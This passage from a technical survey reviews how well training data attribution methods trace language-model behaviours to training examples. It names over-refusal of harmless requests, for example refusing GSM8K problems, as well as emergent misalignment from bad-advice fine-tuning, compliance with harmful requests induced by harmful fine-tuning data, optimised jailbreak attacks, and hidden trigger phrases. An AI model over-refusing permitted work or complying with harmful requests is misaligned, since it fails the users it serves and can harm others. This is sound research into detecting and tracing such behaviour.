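This is an 85% reduction, but it required removing much more data. The four models chosen by the best ranking supplied 92,622 accepted responses, about a quarter of the total, and the removal also covered pairs in which they supplied only the rejected response. The toxicity judge's four models supplied about 32,000 accepted responses. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of which models were chosen from the effect of how much data was removed. Removing four random models that supplied a similar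 amount of data would show how much the choice mattered.

### When removing high-scoring examples has little effect

The mislabelled pairs were a minority that contradicted the rest of the data. Three other studies from 2026 changed fine-tuning data that was more ordinary, and their results were less consistent.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several changes to the same high-scoring examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instruction examples. They used influence functions with EK-FAC to pick the 1,600 examples that most supported a behaviour and the 1,600 that most opposed it. They deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses, and retrained after each change with the examples in the same order.

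The table gives their results for refusal in OLMo 2 7B on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer responses, and the score without any change was 0.841.

| Change | Supporting examples | Opposing examples | Random examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
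| Rewritten as agreement to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Influence scores are supposed to predict the effect of deleting training examples, yet deleting the supporting examples had the same effect as deleting the opposing ones. Doubling the weights moved the score in the wrong direction for both sets. The main experiments, which tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, had similar results. Neither deletion nor extra weight had a consistent effect in any of the four models, and changing 5% of the data instead of 2.5% didn't help.

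Rewriting examples had much larger effects. OLMo 2 7B originally declined 46.9% of the unanswerable questions. This rose to 50.2% when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples as statements that the model couldn't answer, 59.7% when they rewrote the supporting examples, and 63.3% when they rewrote the opposing ones. In tests on OLMo 2 1B, rewriting worked better with examples selected by influence functions than with those selected by TRAK, plain gradient similarity or a linear probe.

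But successful rewriting doesn't show that the original examples caused the original behaviour. Replacing 1,600 answers with refusals adds 1,600 new examples of refusing, and the scores show only where those new examples have the most effect. Luo and colleagues also make this distinction. The advantage over rewriting random examples varied too. On a set of disguised harmful requests, rewriting random examples as agreement to comply reduced the safety score from 0.792 to 0.346, nearly as low as the 0.334 from rewriting the supporting examples. Swapping preference labels in OLMo 2 has the same weakness, since each swapped pair trains the model towards the opposite preference, so removing pairs gives better evidence of their original effect.

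Deleting 1,600 refusal examples probably leaves plenty of others that teach the same behaviour. The mislabelled OLMo 2 pairs had fewer substitutes, which may be why removing less than 1% of the data had a noticeable effect. The scores may also have been poor, because Luo and colleagues measured the average log-probability of 300 refusals without subtracting that of a rival response.

### Removing a fifth of the data

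Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did find that removing training examples had an effect, using a contrast and more training runs. They studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to 44 other questions misaligned. To compute the scores, they sampled ten answers per question and weighted each answer's gradient by how much better or worse aligned it was than the average for that question. This resembles the sampled contrast between refusals and burglary guides.

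They removed 20% of the examples and retrained with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. Random removal made almost no difference. Removing the most influential examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, rated most harmful had no significant effect. How harmful an example looked was therefore a poor guide to how much it affected misalignment, at least when every example gave bad advice.

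Paulo and colleagues also trained models on separate tenths of the data. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. Between these extremes, misalignment generally rose with influence, with some reversals. Part of the difference came from how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%.

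The scores ranked the examples well, but removing the top 20% left most of the misalignment. The remaining examples taught the same kind of behaviour, and training a model on only the least influential ones could still make it misaligned. An investigator who removed the top-ranked examples and saw only a small change could wrongly conclude that bad advice was not the cause.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched general instruction data for examples that weaken a model's resistance to attack. They scored each of the 939,343 fine-tuning examples in Tülu 3 by its similarity to 43,469 unsafe exchanges, using gradients from the last four blocks of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model. They removed the highest-scoring 20%, trained other models on the rest with three seeds each, and tested them on harmful requests followed by text optimised to make the models comply.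 The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The gradient filter gave the lowest rate in every case and also worked best against a different attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. General abilities mostly stayed about the same. Refusals of safe requests rose slightly for OLMo 2 1B and fell slightly for the others, so the models did not simply learn to refuse more.

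However, Reddy and colleagues found that the filter had removed a lot of safety training data. It deleted 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two collections that include refusals of harmful requests. One removed example was a plain refusal to help with illegal content, which may have scored highly because it shares its subject with unsafe answers. The filter improved safety overall, but this doesn't mean each removed example had made the models less safe.

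Using a contrast did not clearly solve the problem. Reddy and colleagues also tested an earlier filter that scores each example by its similarity to unsafe answers minus its similarity to safe answers to the same requests. With that filter, attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against Qwen and 49.0% against OLMo. The two filters differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast.

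The removed examples more often contained failed attempts to run code, arithmetic told as a story, and direct coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns only suggestive. Removing only the failed code runs and retraining would test whether they weaken safety.

The studies' results also conflict on whether scores from one model can explain another. The small Qwen model's scores were useful for all four models in the table, and Luo and colleagues usually found better examples to rewrite with rankings from OLMo 2 1B than by choosing at random. But Paulo and colleagues found that a model's own scores were generally more effective than another model's. On two of their three datasets, the scores of different models were sometimes negatively correlated. Scores from the model that produced a disputed response are therefore a safer way to explain it.

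### When harmless requests are refused

Refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful training requests. A model might then refuse to help someone locked out of their own house because their question resembles a burglary request.

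To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harmful intent but keep the rest of the wording where possible. They also made three more versions of each rewritten request, each less like the original. They then trained models to refuse the harmful requests and measured how often the models refused the harmless versions. In the mixed condition, they gave refusals a weight of 0.2 in training and ordinary harmless examples a weight of 0.8.

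| Model and harmless request | Before training (%) | Refusals only (%) | Mixed training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, closest wording | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, most distant wording | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, closest wording | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, most distant wording | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

The Llama 3 model had been altered to refuse less, and the Llama 2 model was trained with a variant that places a short compliant opening before each refusal. After mixed training, both models refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Llama 2 model's activations. In a separate set of harmless questions, the ones it refused were closer to the rewritten requests than the ones it answered were.

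Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. After training with ordinary harmless examples, the Llama 3 model also refused 95.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. Replacing about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones based on the rewritten requests reduced this to 1.0%, and reduced refusals on a difficult set of harmless requests from 99.9% to 59.2%. However, compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures exclude refusals phrased differently.

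This study computed no attribution scores, but it affects how to interpret them. A high score for the forged-prescription refusal could mean that this example taught the model to recognise harm or to refuse questions that begin in a certain way. If many of the refused training requests also had word limits, a word limit could become a cue for refusing. One way to check is to give the model harmless requests with the same wording and harmful requests with different wording, and see which it refuses.

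## How often attribution scores are wrong, and why

Retraining without a high-scoring group of examples shows whether the group mattered, but not how many of its members were scored correctly. Measuring an error rate requires cases where the right answer is known. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by removing all the text with a particular property from a training set. They confirmed that a model trained on the rest lacked the corresponding ability, then tested whether influence functions could find the removed text among millions of other sentences.

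### Searching for text with a known property

The properties were a large set of facts and four points of English grammar. The first point was which quantifiers can follow "there are" ("few cars", but not "all cars"). The second was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. The third was word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"), and the fourth was reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself").

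For each point of grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on all the data and another without the sentences that had a related property. They kept only the test pairs on which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not. For those pairs, they scored 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top 10 had the property.

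They compared three versions of influence functions. GradSim leaves out the curvature, and K-FAC approximates it with small matrices. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for tracing facts, estimates it from compressed gradients. The table gives the average percentage of the top 10 that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last column compares the best of the three with BM25, the keyword search that doesn't use the model.

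| Property | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Lower |
| Word order in questions | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | About the same |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |

For facts, the best result was 35% with this model and 26% with a model trained on Wikipedia.

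BM25 found the reflexives perfectly because a short list of words defines the property. It did badly on facts, partly because of the contrast. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". Without the subtraction, BM25 found facts much better.

For influence functions, the contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, where ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone found far fewer sentences with the property. It made little difference for the other two points of grammar or for facts. Someone studying the burglary request can't tell in advance whether the contrast will matter, so using it is safer.

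The right answers in this test are not completely reliable, especially for facts. The Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported right. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of one of those 659 facts and, for less common names, sentences that named either part. The model trained on the filtered text still got 398 of the 659 right. It may have learned them from wording that the filter missed, or got them right by giving common answers.

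Filtering also made some wrong answers right. The table shows how many test items changed in each direction.

| Property | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Best result for the top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, 5.6-billion-token model | 52 | 30 | 35% |
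| Facts, Wikipedia model | 261 | 158 | 26% |

Filtering may produce some gains by making wrong answers less likely. With most mentions of Warsaw gone, for example, the model may stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the full and filtered models also saw their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, so some answers probably changed by chance. If chance causes as many losses as gains, more than half of the losses may have nothing to do with the missing sentences, and no method could trace those losses to them. The results were best where filtering produced almost no gains, which fits this explanation, but six cases are too few to establish it.

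Filter errors may also have caused the test to count some correct picks as mistakes. In a sample that Sindlinger and colleagues checked by hand, the filter for word order in questions caught only 62% of the sentences it should have.

A list full of sentences with the right property is also weaker evidence than it seems. For reflexives and word order in questions, the lists were only slightly better for pairs the model had learned from the removed text than for pairs it had not learned. All these models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to modern chat models.

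### Text that states a thing and text that changes the output

Many of the sentences counted as mistakes were still related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but may still help. For facts, 19% of the Wikipedia model's top 10 sentences under K-FAC mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% of the top sentences had no full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks more like a flaw in the method. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the step that divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

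Checking for the property can't show whether the model learned anything from the related sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested this by retraining. For each of 15 points of grammar, the study set aside the sentences that directly show the rule and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data. It then trained new models without those 60,000, using the same starting parameters and data order as the originals. It tested the new models on sentence pairs that were not used in the selection.

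Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all 15 grammar rules and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs lowered accuracy less than removing the chosen ones. Removing the sentences chosen for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3.

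Direct examples of a rule were more common among the top-scoring sentences than in the data as a whole, but for most rules they made up less than a fifth of the top 60,000. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 random sentences that directly show the rule did less damage than removing the 60,000 influential sentences that don't. Some of the attributions that Sindlinger and colleagues had to count as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

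These results are about large groups, and they don't show that any single high-scoring sentence mattered or that the scores predict how far accuracy will fall. The hand-written filters may also have left some direct examples among the 60,000.

The passages that state a fact can also differ from those that most influence the model's answer. When Chang and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked passage, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 1.90 percentage points with TrackStar and 0.81 with BM25. Over the top 10 passages, the averages were 0.90 and 0.41. TrackStar's passages also raised the probability more than sentences known to state the fact did.

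TrackStar was about equally good at finding passages that state a fact whether the model got the fact right (mean reciprocal rank of 0.358) or wrong (0.379). Finding a passage that states a fact therefore shows that the information was in the training data, but not that the model learned it. The extra training step raised the probability about twice as much for facts the model got wrong (1.42 points compared with 0.69), perhaps because there was more left to learn.

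If the model had written the burglary guide, a keyword search might therefore be the best way to find out where it learned a technique for opening locks, but not why it complied.

### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

The grammar experiments used small models trained from scratch. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on chat models with about 7 billion parameters after low-rank fine-tuning. The influence functions performed poorly in most settings.

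Their first test is close to the burglary case. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with varying numbers of harmless examples. With 230 harmless examples in the mix, fine-tuning raised the share of new harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24% to 90.48%. After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the share was 0.48%, so the 20 harmful examples caused the change. For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned model, a method passed if its top-ranked training example was one of the 20.

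| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful | Llama 2, 25% | Llama 2, 8% | Mistral, 50% harmful | Mistral, 25% | Mistral, 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients without curvature | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Activation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 |

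LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating the curvature. When 8% of the examples were harmful, two of the methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on Llama 2, while picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time. Noise alone can't explain a result that far below chance. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have ranked first for almost every query, which is a known weakness of gradient scores.

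In one case, the model had explained how to commit insider trading. DataInf traced the answer to an example about recycling paper, and the other two gradient methods traced it to an explanation of linear regression. Activation similarity ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity highest. The recycling and insider-trading answers are both numbered lists, and this shared format may have affected DataInf's score. Li and colleagues measured the loss on the harmful answer alone. Subtracting the influence on a refusal might have removed some of the effect of format, but they did not test this.

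Activation similarity was also less complete than the table suggests. With Mistral and 8% harmful data, the example it ranked first was nearly always harmful, but only 16.1% of its top 20 were. It would work well for finding one relevant example but poorly for finding all those an investigator should remove.

Of the other two tests, one measured how often the top-ranked example belonged to the same category as the query, and the other measured how often it contained the same hidden trigger phrase. On simple arithmetic, influence functions ranked an example with the right type of calculation first 94% to 99% of the time. On a task with ten types of sentence rewriting, they scored 14% to 54%, while activation similarity scored 100%. On the trigger test, they scored 72% to 82% with one phrase but 16% to 43% with five.

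These two tests favour methods based on resemblance, because they assume the most influential example is in the same category as the query. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* shows that this can be false. The harmful-data test is more convincing, since separate fine-tuning runs showed which group was responsible. Even in that test, the 20 examples may have been partly interchangeable, so each could have had a small leave-one-out effect.

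### What better approximations have changed

Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures: the approximations to the inverse Hessian are inaccurate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and changing a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour.

Later work partly supports the first explanation. Li and colleagues did not test K-FAC or EK-FAC, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC was the best of the three methods on every point of grammar they studied. They also cite Hong and colleagues, who found in 2025 that EK-FAC has a smaller approximation error than ignoring the curvature, and Quirke and colleagues, who found in 2026 that EK-FAC is closer than TrackStar to the leave-one-out effect in fine-tuned models. But Jaburi and colleagues, whom they also cite, found in 2025 that ignoring the curvature often works equally well.

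MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a fine-tuned language model are stronger evidence for the first two explanations together, because MAGIC doesn't approximate the Hessian or assume that training has converged.

The third objection is that the influence formula converts a change in parameters into a change in a measured quantity, but that quantity may not represent the behaviour. Better curvature estimates can't resolve this. A response contrast or an internal direction may represent the behaviour better than the loss on one harmful answer does, and Kowal and colleagues' retraining results with internal directions are encouraging. No one seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' harmful-data test with both a better measured quantity and a better approximation, which would show how much of the failure came from each.

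### When methods disagree

When the right answer is unknown, a score can be compared with another method's, but methods that use different kinds of information often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth tested how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two training examples another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. Between methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word matching and text embeddings.

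Rankings from gradient methods with and without a curvature correction had almost no correlation on average, yet one ranking could predict fairly well which of two examples the other would place higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the correction changes the scores but keeps information about which example matters more.

However, their test would also give this result if one method reversed the other's ranking. For each query, they predict one method's choices from the other's score differences using a single fitted weight, which can be negative. If one method ranks three examples A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the correlation is −1, but the predictions are perfect. Good predictions with an average correlation near zero probably mean that the two methods agree for some queries and rank examples in roughly opposite orders for others.

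This would be a serious problem when explaining one response. If the ranking for the burglary request were reversed, the examples one method lists as supporting the refusal would be the ones the other lists as opposing it. The predictions were also much worse on general instruction data, which is the most similar to a chat model's training, with an accuracy of only 56% for one pair of gradient methods.

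Even different ways of computing the same formula can disagree. Sindlinger and colleagues compared a version of K-FAC that compresses the queries with versions that compress the training gradients. Rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, but the share of the top 10 with the right property differed by at most 6 percentage points. These figures are rough because there were only 16 test pairs per point of grammar, but they suggest that claims about what kind of text ranks highly are safer than claims about a particular sentence.

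Two methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is correct. In Li and colleagues' test, LiSSA and the plain gradient method returned the same irrelevant example about linear regression.

### The same data with another seed

Scores from two training runs can differ without either being wrong, because training the same model on the same data with a different seed can change both the response and the examples that contributed to it. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK vary considerably when only the order of the data changes. In one comparison, a training example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

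The example may really have mattered more in the first run. A score from one run can help explain that run's model, but it may be misleading about how models trained on the same data tend to behave.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* offers a way to study that tendency. It treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distribution of the measured quantity with the example and the distribution without it. One can measure this difference in several ways:

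- Mean influence is the change in the average.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the results vary between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, roughly how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the response contrast for the burglary request is +0.3 in every run that includes a certain training example. Without the example, the contrast is +2.0 in half the runs and −1.4 in the other half. The average is still +0.3, so the mean influence is zero. But half of the models now favour the guide, the variance rises from 0 to 2.89, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1.7. An investigator who looked only at averages would conclude that the example didn't matter.

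The paper shows a similar effect in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a neighbouring point barely changed the average but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The researchers also found images of handwritten digits whose removal mainly affects the variance, and confirmed this by retraining.

One method estimates how removing a training example would change a model's results, without retraining for every example. It starts with several models trained on all the data. For each model, it uses the derivative through the training run to estimate what that run would have produced without the example. It then compares these estimates with the original results across all the models. In a test with a small network, the distribution of the estimates was closer to that of real retraining than the original distribution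 was.

The paper also justifies influence functions in a new way, by showing that under certain assumptions they approximate the result of differentiating through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss is not convex. This may explain why they sometimes work in neural networks. But the approximation describes how the distribution changes, so it doesn't guarantee a correct score for a single run.

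### Why a near-tie is the hardest case

Chance matters most when the two behaviours are almost equally likely. Suppose the response contrast follows a bell curve across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing a set of examples lowers its average by 0.3. The table shows what happens for three averages.

| Average contrast | Runs that favour refusal | Chance that two runs on the same data disagree | Runs that favour refusal without the set |
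| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3.0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |
| +1.0 | 98% | 4% | 92% |
| +0.1 | 58% | 49% | 34% |

The set has the same effect on the contrast in every row. When the average is +3.0, removing the set almost never changes which response the model favours. When the average is +0.1, removing the set often does, but so does retraining on the same data. In that case, someone who retrained once without the set and got the burglary guide would have learned very little. Even showing that the average is above zero by two standard errors would take about 100 runs.

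Small errors in the scores also matter more near a tie. Suppose that training on some examples raised the contrast by a total of 10.1 and training on others lowered it by 10.0, for a net change of +0.1. An error of 2% in either total could reverse the sign. If the totals were 13 and 10, reversing the sign would take an error of at least 23%.

Sampling the response adds more uncertainty. If the contrast compares the total probability of all refusals with that of all guides, a value of +0.1 means the model refuses only about 52% of the time.

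A near-tie makes it easier to find examples whose removal changes the response. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* found that removing influential sentences generally hurt the models most on rules they had not learned well. Its scores also gave more weight to sentence pairs where the model had a weak or wrong preference. A pair with equal log-probabilities had a weight of 0.5, while one that the model got right by a margin of 3 had a weight of about 0.05.

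But when removing any of many different sets of examples could change the response, finding one such set doesn't make it the explanation. If the average contrast for the burglary request is +0.1, removing the forged-prescription refusal and a few similar examples might turn a refusal into a guide, and removing some bread recipes might make a refusal more likely. An investigator should measure the change in the contrast instead of counting changed responses. Testing versions of the request that are further from the tie, such as ones with a more obvious crime or a stricter word limit, also helps show whether the same examples still matter.

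## Cost, missing data and several stages of training

A near-tie requires repeating the attribution for several seeds and several versions of the request, which multiplies the computation needed. A gradient method requires fitting the curvature, computing and storing a gradient for every training example, scoring the gradients against the query, and checking the result by retraining.

In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters, with 500 training examples per query.

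| Method | Preparation | Time per query | Rank correlation with conjugate gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjugate gradients | None | 15 minutes | – |
| LiSSA | None | 75 minutes | 0.52 |
| EK-FAC | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds | 0.61 |
| Gradients without curvature | None | 5.8 seconds | 0.22 |
| TRAK | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds | 0.01 |

EK-FAC's preparation happens only once, so from the fifth query onwards it takes less total time than conjugate gradients. The correlations are calculated against the conjugate gradient results, so they measure how closely each method approximates the influence formula, not how well it predicts the effect of retraining.

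Storage depends mainly on compression. At two bytes per number, one full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, so the 378,341 preference pairs in Xiao and Aranguri's data would take about 5.3 million GB. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers reduces the total to about 6 GB. At the same size, gradients for a billion pretraining documents would take about 16 TB, which fits on one large hard disk. For pretraining data, computing a billion gradients is harder than storing them.

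Ranking the OLMo 2 preference pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU with the activation method and 128 hours with LESS. Retraining can take far more compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for its retraining checks, about 475 times as many as the activation method and 45 times as many as LESS. Each of its 270 small models took between 13 and 27 hours to train on an H100. Retraining OLMo 2 five times under each of the four conditions described earlier would take only 20 runs, but each would repeat preference training on a model about 100 times as large.

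### What the savings give up

Gradients can sometimes be stored in less space without losing accuracy. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its full gradient has one number for each. That gradient is a sum over tokens of each token's input multiplied by its error signal, so *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can store the inputs and error signals instead. For a 100-token refusal, this takes 819,200 numbers for the layer, about a twentieth as many. For texts longer than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The software chooses between the two forms for each layer and operation by estimating which takes less computation.

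Random projection saves much more space but adds noise. If each gradient is projected to *d* numbers, the cosine between two gradients has an error of roughly 1/√*d*, which is 0.011 for 8,192 numbers. Among 378,000 pairs unrelated to the query, about one would score above 0.05 by chance. The noise hardly matters if the important pairs score 0.3, but it could matter if thousands of refusals each contribute a little.

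*LoRIF* compresses the projected gradients further by storing low-rank approximations of them. Suppose the 8,192 numbers form a table of 64 rows and 128 columns. The best approximation of the table as one column times one row takes only 192 numbers (64 + 128), which would reduce the 16 TB to about 0.4 TB. This approximation loses any part of the gradient that doesn't fit the pattern.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids computing most of the gradients. It computes influence scores for a sample of texts, then trains a small text encoder to produce embeddings whose cosine similarities approximate those scores. With Qwen3-4B as the target, the encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA. In a separate test with a different model, Influcoder was nearly as good as LESS at finding 66 toxic examples hidden among 10,000 texts, with an average precision of 0.65 compared with 0.66. It took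 about six minutes including setup, while LESS took 80.

However, the encoder's accuracy drops significantly on data unlike its training data, so it is poorly suited to an unusual request such as the burglary one. The main accuracy test averaged each training example's influence over 800 queries, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on any single query. Because the encoder approximates cosines, subtracting its score for the burglary guide from its score for the refusal would not give the influence on the response contrast.

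### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to save compute is to run the attribution on a smaller model, called a proxy. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models similarly. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the largest model, although the small model took 175 times less compute to train. The smallest model took 370 times less compute than the largest, and its results matched the largest model's less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

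A small model's losses could follow a large model's even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. A proxy for the burglary case might therefore not need to refuse reliably or keep to a word limit. But none of the six test sets measured refusals, and changing a whole dataset is a much bigger change than removing a few examples. On individual test questions, the match was good for most of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but weaker for SQuAD.

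Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, using TRAK scores from a proxy up to 1,000 times smaller reduced the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19, but the larger model's score was already low. For language models, Paulo and colleagues found that a model's own scores usually work better than a proxy's, which is a reason to use proxies for a first search and not for the final explanation.

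### What two recent libraries can handle

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library with the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. The library can store gradients on disk for later queries, or score each training example as it is processed and discard the gradient. Discarding gradients lets the library handle very large datasets without compression, but a new query requires another pass through the data.

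The paper compared four methods on GPT-2, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The paper recommends using whichever method comes closest to full differentiation through training within the available compute. MAGIC is difficult to use for many separate responses because each query takes so much compute, but a class of responses can share one query.

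Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC this way on a 7-billion-parameter model, after low-rank fine-tuning on 130 million tokens, many of them about biology. The query was the model's average performance on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored highest and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that MAGIC can find influential data in a model of this size, at least when the query is average performance on a whole test.

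dattri-LLM can record gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code. Liu and colleagues used it to score 512 training sequences with models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. These were tests of speed, and the largest model on which they checked accuracy had 7 billion parameters.

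The accuracy tests removed single sequences and repeated the rest of training exactly. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, compared with 0.833 for Bergson's version of MAGIC, and took less time. But training lasted only 16 steps, which left little time for errors in AdamW-influence to build up.

### What an outsider can estimate

The developer of a commercial chat model usually holds the weights, the training data and any checkpoints, while an outsider may have none of them. The table shows what each kind of access allows.

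| What the investigator has | What they can do |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, data and checkpoints, as with OLMo 2 | Use any of the methods and check the results by retraining |
| Final weights only, as with many open models | Score texts they supply, and attribute the effects of their own fine-tuning |
| Training data and the type of architecture | Train a proxy and attribute its responses |
| The ability to send requests | Test behaviour, but not trace it to training examples |

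Someone with only the final weights could write a new refusal and estimate how much training on it would raise the response contrast. This could show what kinds of text push the model towards refusing, but not whether the developer trained on such text. MAGIC and SOURCE also need intermediate checkpoints. Some open models, such as Llama and Qwen, were released without them, and for these models Quirke and colleagues limit the two methods to fine-tuning that investigators do themselves.

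In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well proxy models work when the target's weights are secret. They trained each proxy on the target's data, computed TRAK scores, and used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how well those scores predicted the results of retraining the target. Similar architecture mattered more than similar size. For a small image network called ResNet-9, a version with a quarter of the parameters had an LDS of 0.28, compared with 0.32 for an exact copy, while the larger but differently built ResNet-18 had only 0.10. For GPT-2, an exact copy scored 0.17, a model two-thirds the size scored 0.16, and one with 3% of the parameters scored 0.10.

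Also training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs barely changed the results. Two models can give similar answers and still have quite different gradients, so access to a chat model's responses doesn't make up for a poor guess about its architecture.

Scores from the original GPT-2, before it had trained on the data in question, had an LDS of 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 for scores from the fine-tuned version. This is convenient for choosing data before training. It also suggests that such scores mostly reflect how the data would affect any similar model. They may not explain much about how one particular model came to refuse the burglary request, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS can't test whether they do.

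Their experiments all assume that the outsider has the training data, partly because laws increasingly require developers to disclose it. But the EU's AI Act, one of their examples, requires a detailed summary of that data, and nobody can compute an example's gradient from a summary.

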